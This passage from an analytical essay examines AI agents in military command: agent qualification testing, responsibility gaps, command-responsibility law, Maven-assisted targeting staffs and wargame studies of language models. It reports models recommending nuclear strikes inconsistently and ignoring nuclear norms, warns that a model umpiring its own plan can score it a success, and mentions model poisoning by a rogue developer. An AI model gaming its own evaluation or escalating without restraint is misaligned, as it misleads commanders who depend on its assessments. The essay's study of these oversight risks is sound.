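Commanders would qualify each agent for particular tasks, as armies certify soldiers. Nichols takes the qualification record from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics problem that would take a skilled person 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Someone who knew only the average length of task it could manage would not have expected either result.

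Qualifying agents by task is a sound idea, whether or not they are called "subordinates". But the tests would need more than six attempts, because six successes in six are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An enemy trying to make the agent fail would lower the success rate further.

Nichols's evidence that agents can follow intent comes from a hobby. Since 2023 Nichols has run agents, now dozens of them, on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers in a Maryland basement. Their mission is to find and buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers do, and they keep working when Nichols is out of reach. Nichols reports failing at first to convey intent to them, then learning how.

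The project shows that one patient person can direct many agents by telling them the purpose of their work. But a misunderstood order in the basement only wastes some money, and the sellers aren't trying to deceive the agents to kill anyone. The same person also sets the goal and judges the results. A military unit would have to test agents against an opponent, and have someone other than the person who set the goal judge the results, before its commander could rely on them when they were out of contact.

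### The responsibility gap

In 2007, long before the debate on minotaurs, Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could kill people without anyone being responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could control or foresee it.
2. A weapon that learns and selects its own targets may choose one that neither its programmers nor its commander chose or could have predicted.
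3. It would then be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for that choice.
4. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for the death.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame, as IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* explains. The argument concerns deaths that occur even though everyone meant well and took reasonable care. It doesn't cover an officer who deliberately sends a drone against civilians, since that officer is plainly guilty.

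Most replies attack the second and third steps. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, discuss AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war. They argue that a machine decides something only because people have let it, so the outcome can always be traced back through a chain of human decisions. Hepworth and colleagues, who include Assaad, apply the same point to weapons. Wood (2024), who also proposed the handler model, writes that in almost all cases some person is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for what follows. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) answers Sparrow's own example by pointing out that the commander could have left the weapon switched off, and could foresee that a machine acting alone might make mistakes.

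These replies are right about the decision to deploy. Suppose tests show that a weapon picks a wrong target once in 200 attacks, and a commander authorises 100 attacks. The chance of at least one wrong strike is about 39 percent. The commander can know in advance that an attack might go wrong, though not which one, and can answer for having judged the risk worth taking.

But a commander can be answerable for taking a risk without being guilty of the death that results. If the mission was important and the risk was low, the commander may have decided well, and the death is closer to an accident than a crime. Soldiers also kill people nobody meant to hit, so the remaining gap in responsibility is less specific to machines than Sparrow suggests.

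The chain of decisions also doesn't show who failed. The true error rate may be far higher than the figure the commander received, as with the vehicle detector that nobody had tested in snow, and several people may share the fault. Assaad and Williams acknowledge that errors in complex systems can be hard to trace. To find out who was at fault, a force has to record who decided what at the time.

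Some philosophers would close the gap by having a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This guarantees that there is somebody to blame, but it doesn't answer the other half of Sparrow's complaint, that the blame would be unfair.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, and Bode also uses it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the automated system and the organisations behind it. That person is usually the nearest operator, because their name is in the log and they were at the controls.

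Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane, well-trained soldier who has lost the freedom to decide, the knowledge of what is going on and the means to act because of a complicated system. A "bad apple", by contrast, does wrong knowingly. On her account, a cooked apple isn't responsible for the decision.

More capable machines may make the problem worse. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found that when a system is far more capable than its operator, the operator almost necessarily has little causal responsibility for the outcome. Governments nevertheless promise to keep a person in the loop, and this person remains easy to identify and punish.

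In the evacuation story, the commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway along it. If the casualty had died on the road, the record would show that an officer approved the delay, even though turning back by then would only have added to it. The record of an approval that comes too late to change anything should include the time the machine acted, so that an investigator can see which decision came first.

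Fear of a responsibility gap can itself create a crumple zone. An armed force worried that nobody will be responsible may require an officer to sign for every machine, but that officer may have no more control than before.

### What the law expects a commander to know

Under the international law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty when subordinates commit war crimes, even if the commander did not commit them personally. The prosecution must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, had the required knowledge, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them punished.

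International criminal law has used two tests for the knowledge that makes a commander responsible. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether commanders knew or "had reason to know", meaning they already had some information pointing to the danger. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses "should have known" for military commanders, which seems to cover those who failed to find out. The statute binds Britain and Australia, among others, but the United States has not joined the court.

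The doctrine fits machines badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a crime usually requires a guilty mind. It still applies when an operator deliberately aims a drone at civilians and the commander ignores it. If the drone itself makes the mistake, prosecutors would have to rely on what the commander personally did, such as ordering an attack without proper precautions. War crimes of that kind generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness, and carelessness is rarely enough.

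This leaves a gap, though a narrower one than Sparrow's. If soldiers keep firing at people who have plainly surrendered, and their commander should have known they would, the commander may be guilty. If a drone does the same because its software can't recognise surrender, no subordinate has committed a crime, so an equally careless commander may escape an international court. National military law can fill part of the gap. American officers, for example, can face a court martial for neglecting their duties. The state also has to answer for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

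Signing an advance directive would help to show what a commander knew. If the directive gives an error rate for snow, the commander can't easily claim not to have known that rate. Signing would also help to establish the link that lawyers look for between a distant machine and an identifiable person who directs it and answers for it.

But a signature doesn't prove that anyone understood the document. Devitt expects the officer who prepares and signs a directive to know the system intimately, and more senior commanders to understand at least its main limits and decision points, so someone who signs 80 pages in five minutes meets neither standard. Devitt compares a commander's signature with a patient's consent, which is invalid if the doctor withheld important facts. A commander who was told only part of the truth hasn't made a free decision either, and the responsibility moves to whoever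 withheld the rest. A commander who never asked is in a weaker position, at least where the law says "should have known".

A commander's signature also reflects only what they knew when they signed, but their duty to prevent harm continues. Suppose a commander signs a directive to use drones that hit the wrong target once in 200 attacks in tests. In the first 20 attacks, the drones hit two civilian lorries. If the test error rate still held, the chance of two or more such mistakes would be less than 0.5%, so something has probably changed. Once reports of these strikes arrive, the commander has reason to know that the drones are more dangerous than the tests indicated, and can't rely on the signature to justify the next attack.

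The directive could allow for this by naming the person who must collect the strike reports and stating when the permission lapses, for example after two wrong strikes in 20. The commander would then have to look at the evidence and sign again before the drones could fly.

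## What happens to commanders and their staffs

If a commander has to study the strike reports before signing again, the commander needs staff to collect those reports and notice when something is wrong with them. Armed forces are now keen to give much of this work to AI.

### A day of air strikes, planned twice

Planning a day of US air strikes takes 72 hours. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) goes through this planning cycle stage by stage and proposes an AI decision-support system for it. The system does not exist yet.

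Suppose the target is a warehouse that may hold missiles, and the strikes begin on Friday morning. On Tuesday the staff turns guidance from higher headquarters into a directive. From Tuesday evening, officers at several commands propose, check and rank targets, mostly in spreadsheets and slides. They lock the list on Wednesday evening. Meanwhile, planners choose a weapon for the warehouse and ask a squadron whether it has the aircraft, bombs and crew. By Thursday morning they have a master plan that coordinates this strike with many others, and with the escorts and tanker aircraft. On Thursday afternoon the staff writes the orders, with call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times for every aircraft.

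The table shows how the same work might go if AI did most of it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would still leave the choice of weapon to experienced people, because they doubt that software can make that choice reliably.

| Step | What AI does | What people now do | Check that may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Keeps every report on the warehouse in one current file | Read the file and settle conflicts the software flags | A phone call in which someone mentions that the picture is six months old |
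| Drafting | Writes the case for attacking the warehouse | Edit the draft | The gaps an officer notices while trying to write the case |
| Comparing options | Fits aircraft, weapons and tankers into a schedule within minutes | Review the schedule and ask for changes | The squadron's chance to object, and the planners' memory of what they rejected |
| Writing orders | Fills in the order forms | Approve the orders | Several hours in which late news could arrive |

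The old checks often failed. If one command moves a warehouse to the no-strike list while another works from an old spreadsheet, aircraft may bomb it anyway. A single shared file prevents this, but it can also make errors harder to notice, because everyone sees the same wrong entry and there is no conflicting copy that might prompt someone to question it. Officers have learned to double-check what they receive, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that they may stop if they think the system already does it.

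Matching aircraft to targets now takes 12 to 18 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software might cut this to a few hours. If matching took three hours, and preparing the orders took one hour instead of six, the cycle would still last 52 to 58 hours. Much of the remaining time would go on setting priorities and checking targets, so anyone told to save more time would look there next. A headquarters could instead use the saved hours for more checking.

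A faster cycle would also shorten the wait to strike targets that suddenly become urgent. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to strike such targets. Software could rework the whole schedule around a late addition, but that target would get less scrutiny than those proposed earlier unless the headquarters set a minimum time for review.

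### Twenty people and two thousand

The comparison between about 20 people using Maven and the 2,000-person targeting cell of the Iraq war comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco's team interviewed people from the 18th Airborne Corps, the Pentagon and Maven's contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. They were studying how the Army got the software built, and they left out details of its use because it was in operational service, so the comparison doesn't include times or target counts.

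The comparison may also count staff differently. The 20 people were in the corps's own targeting cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The count of 20 seems to leave out anyone who supported them from elsewhere, and at least 21 companies took part in developing Maven. The corps's first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the success to 2022. The saving is probably real and large, but a ratio of 100 to one is not a sound basis for planning an army's staff cuts.

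Other figures are goals or recollections. Army leaders want to reach 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A British brigadier told RUSI in 2021 that a brigade had cut the time for parts of its planning tenfold. The US Air Force's DASH experiments measured how long people and software took, but only on small parts of the job.

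Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's version of Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. Some accounts give August, when the Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's training centre in Norway, posted *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The status means that the software meets the requirements of NATO's operational command, but it isn't evidence that headquarters make better decisions with it.

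NATO has published little about what its exercises measured. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that some 550 people used Maven at the training centre. NCIA, NATO's communications agency, credits Maven with "faster data processing" in the exercise Steadfast Duel in 2025, but gives no figures. In Steadfast Deterrence in 2026, the training centre tested how well Maven could help script the exercise and produce the opposing force's responses. NATO Allied Command Transformation says planners can edit the storylines Maven drafts. This is evidence of how well Maven helps run an exercise, not of how well it helps fight a war. The test is also circular if Maven helps a headquarters plan as well as helping write the enemy's moves, because the enemy may never do anything Maven would not have predicted.

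NATO is already planning to use AI to reduce staff numbers. In March 2026, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of its headquarters, told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". By June, the head of the training centre had orders to prepare exercises with fewer people and more AI, NTSA reports.

RUSI doubts that headquarters will shrink as far as the technology allows. Headquarters keep spare people because people tire and make mistakes, and because enemies try to destroy headquarters. Faster planning could even add work if the planning cycle ran day and night. Relying on one platform makes spare people more important. Defense One reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older American systems. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000, a staff cut to 20 could do only about 1 percent of that work when Maven failed.

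### What is left for the commander

RUSI compares the traditional ideal of a commander to a kingfisher, which spots its moment and dives. It thinks a flock of starlings is a better model for future command, because decisions will come from soldiers, civilians and software adjusting to one another. In this model, the commander defines the problem, holds the mixed team together, and challenges software answers that make no sense. RUSI also expects senior commanders to see far more of what small units are doing and to be tempted to take control of them, which would undermine mission command.

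Other proposals would change the staff more radically. A CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) foresees smaller staffs working with AI agents, "AI facilitator" qualifications for mid-grade officers, and records that trace how agents reach their recommendations. Hinote (2024), a retired US Air Force general, goes further in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*. He wants commanders to train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations and send them to subordinate headquarters as a very detailed statement of intent. People would decide whether to go to war, set the rules for using force and decide when to stop early. People and machines would choose the strategy together. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto.

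Ellis (2025), in *What are all these people doing here?*, imagines a headquarters with no people and asks where they would have to be added back. The likely areas include leadership, legal responsibility, ethical judgement and relations with other organisations. Military doctrine already calls most of this command, so the thought experiment suggests that the staff's jobs are much more at risk than the commander's.

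In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders will get worse at their own part of the job if machines do the rest. Their concern is the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see where and when to act, which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*. Commanders develop this ability by making their own judgements, so those who get used to approving a machine's recommendations will have less of it.

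In some research, people accepted wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for the West Point cadets in the aircraft-identification experiment, so the rate depends on the people and the task. Neither figure measures intuition. Commanders could plausibly lose theirs, since people in some other professions have shown signs of losing skills, but there don't seem to be any measurements of commanders before and after they started using AI.

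One reply is that commanders have always depended on other people's filtering. A general's staff reads the patrol reports, leaves most of them out, and presents a map and a few plans. RUSI points out that commanders have trusted fallible humans for millennia. If relying on a filter destroyed intuition, there would have been few good generals since armies became too large for one person to observe.

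Filtering is nothing new, but a general can learn that the intelligence chief tends to exaggerate, and ask somebody else. Officers in different headquarters also make different mistakes, which makes it less likely that they will all be wrong at once. This protection weakens if they all use similar models, a problem Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call "algorithmic monoculture". Suppose each of three headquarters has a 20 percent chance of falling for a decoy. If their mistakes are independent, all three will fall for it 0.8 percent of the time. If they use the same model and the same data, the chance could be as high as 20 percent.

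A shared model also has an advantage, because once somebody discovers the decoy, one update can correct the error at all three headquarters. NATO's Maven can run models from different companies, including Mistral and Meta. Using several would restore some variety, although the headquarters would still share a platform and much of their data.

### How staff work shapes the decision

The strategist M.L.R. Smith argues in Military Strategy Magazine that AI differs from earlier military technology because it can influence how people interpret their purpose and which alternatives they consider. If software offers a commander three ways to take a town, the commander may compare them carefully but never consider going round it.

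Human staffs also steer commanders, sometimes deliberately, by presenting the plan they prefer alongside two bad ones, but the commander can at least question the officer responsible. When using software, commanders could sketch their own plan before seeing its advice, then check what the software left out.

Peter Layton argues in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* that software may also lead armies to favour results it can count. An army can try to win by surprising the enemy until its commanders lose the will to fight, or by attrition, which means destroying soldiers and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them. A computer can easily count destroyed tanks, but it has no good measure of will. Layton therefore expects human-machine teams to drift towards attrition without anyone choosing it. He suggests this happened in Gaza, where low-ranking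 fighters were easier to find than senior commanders and soon dominated the target lists.

Layton also wonders whether AI contributed to Ukraine's shift to static fighting in 2023, but calls this "unprovable". Minefields and trenches alone could explain the shift. Language models weaken his argument somewhat, because they can discuss morale in words. But when the staff wants a ranking, somebody still has to decide how much weight to give an enemy general's fear relative to the number of tanks. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* similarly separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which there are no accurate models.

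The junior posts that AI could replace are also where future commanders learn how a headquarters works. Suppose an army has 400 such posts and officers hold each one for two years, so 200 officers a year gain this experience. If the army cuts the posts to 40, only 20 a year will gain it. If, a decade or so later, the army needs 30 new brigade commanders a year, at least a third of them will lack this experience.

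Some of this loss may not matter, because officers probably learn little about command from correcting slides. Junior officers who no longer do this could spend more time questioning plans, but somebody has to give them that work. RUSI wants smaller headquarters to keep some posts mainly so that officers can learn, and suggests simulations as another way to gain experience. An army that does both will save less money than the technology seems to make possible.

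### Officers and language models in wargames

In a wargame, players make decisions for the opposing sides and umpires decide what happens. Researchers have started to compare how people and language models play. The human players are often security experts or trainees, so the results are only a rough guide to what a commander with a staff would do.

The most direct test may be a Marine Corps tournament of people against AI. Wargaming Weekly (2026) listed it among its top stories in October, in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*. More evidence has been published on how consistent the models are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) reviews studies in which different models gave widely different foreign-policy advice. In one study it covers, rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the decision. In another, some models recommended a nuclear strike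 far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

A staff that asks a model only once won't see that its answers vary between runs. If the model would recommend an attack in six runs out of ten, a commander who sees one run gets a firm recommendation, with no sign that another run could easily have given a different answer.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames that rely on language models should not inform planning or policy without a safety case, a documented, checkable argument that the system is safe for that use. If the same model plays and umpires, it can propose a plan and then score it as a success. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to find weaknesses in the models. NATO's use of Maven to write the enemy's moves carries some of the same danger, though people can still change the script.

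*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (March 2026) compared models with human participants in simulated crises, including one over Taiwan, using the same briefings and lists of actions for both. This makes the comparison fair, but supplying the actions leaves out the work of thinking up options, which is a large part of what a staff does.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) put leading models in charge of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. The models followed several classic theories of strategy, but the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. Models played both sides, so the experiment can't show whether officers would have been more careful.

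The clearest comparison with people comes from an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Lamparth and colleagues gave security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions. The experts and models agreed on about half of the actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but this depended on whether the researchers had a model act out the team's discussion or only state its decision. In the acted-out discussions, the simulated players barely responded to one another.

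Those models are now obsolete, and a model whose choices differ from experts' isn't necessarily wrong, because nobody knows the right moves in a war that hasn't happened. The lack of argument between the simulated players may be the more useful finding for a headquarters. A real staff is valuable partly because the supply officer can tell the operations officer that a plan won't work. An army that replaces both officers with agents should check whether the agents ever point out problems in each other's plans.

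### Who may change the model, stop it or argue with it

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat use the term "delegated infopolitik" for political and ethical choices that end up inside a system's design, where commanders can't see them. Suppose a targeting program flags a vehicle as a possible missile launcher only when its confidence score is at least 90 percent. If a technician lowers that threshold to 70 percent, the program may flag hundreds more vehicles overnight without a signed order from any commander.

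In NATO's Maven, a country can share a picture but label it "not for targeting", and the software can then keep it out of targeting work, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. This enforces the country's wishes better than trusting everyone to read the label. But if that picture were the only recent one showing a playground next to the target, the people checking the target might never see it.

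NATO controls all updates to its own version of Maven. The 18th Airborne Corps gave its users more influence. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it quickly. Central control makes testing easier, but it fixes problems more slowly than local changes do. Hinote goes further and wants subordinate staffs to adjust the algorithms during a battle. Washington Technology reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, also worries about outsiders, such as a "rogue developer" who could poison a model.

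A headquarters could let technicians repair faults but require a commander's approval for any change that affects what the force attacks or how much civilian harm it accepts. It would log who made each change and why, and tell operators before their next shift. The distinction won't always be clear, because a repair that helps a detector work in fog also changes the target list. When in doubt, technicians should have to ask the commander.

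An operator who sees a tool going wrong should be able to pause it immediately, and only the commander should be able to restart it. But operators will hesitate to pause a tool if they know the headquarters can't function without it. Hinote considers a return to purely human command unacceptable in battle, because it would slow operations. RUSI wants forces to keep structures that don't wholly depend on AI, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want a fallback that doesn't use it. Given that hesitation, they have the better argument. Switching the software off for a day during an exercise would show whether the fallback works.

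In the older planning cycle, objections came from people doing their ordinary jobs, such as the squadron planner who knew that a crew wasn't ready. When AI does those jobs, somebody else has to object. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to routinely contest the software's recommendations and commanders to record their reasoning as a narrative that others can audit. The record would help an investigator, but a busy commander could have a chatbot write it.

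An officer whose job is to object can also be ignored as a formality, or may go quiet if promotion depends on the commander. The officer would need access to the original reports, a different model to compare answers with, and the right to send a written objection to the next headquarters up. The "AI facilitator" who runs the agents shouldn't hold the post, because they would be checking their own work. Filling the post day and night takes four officers, each working 42 hours a week, which is a fifth of a staff of 20.
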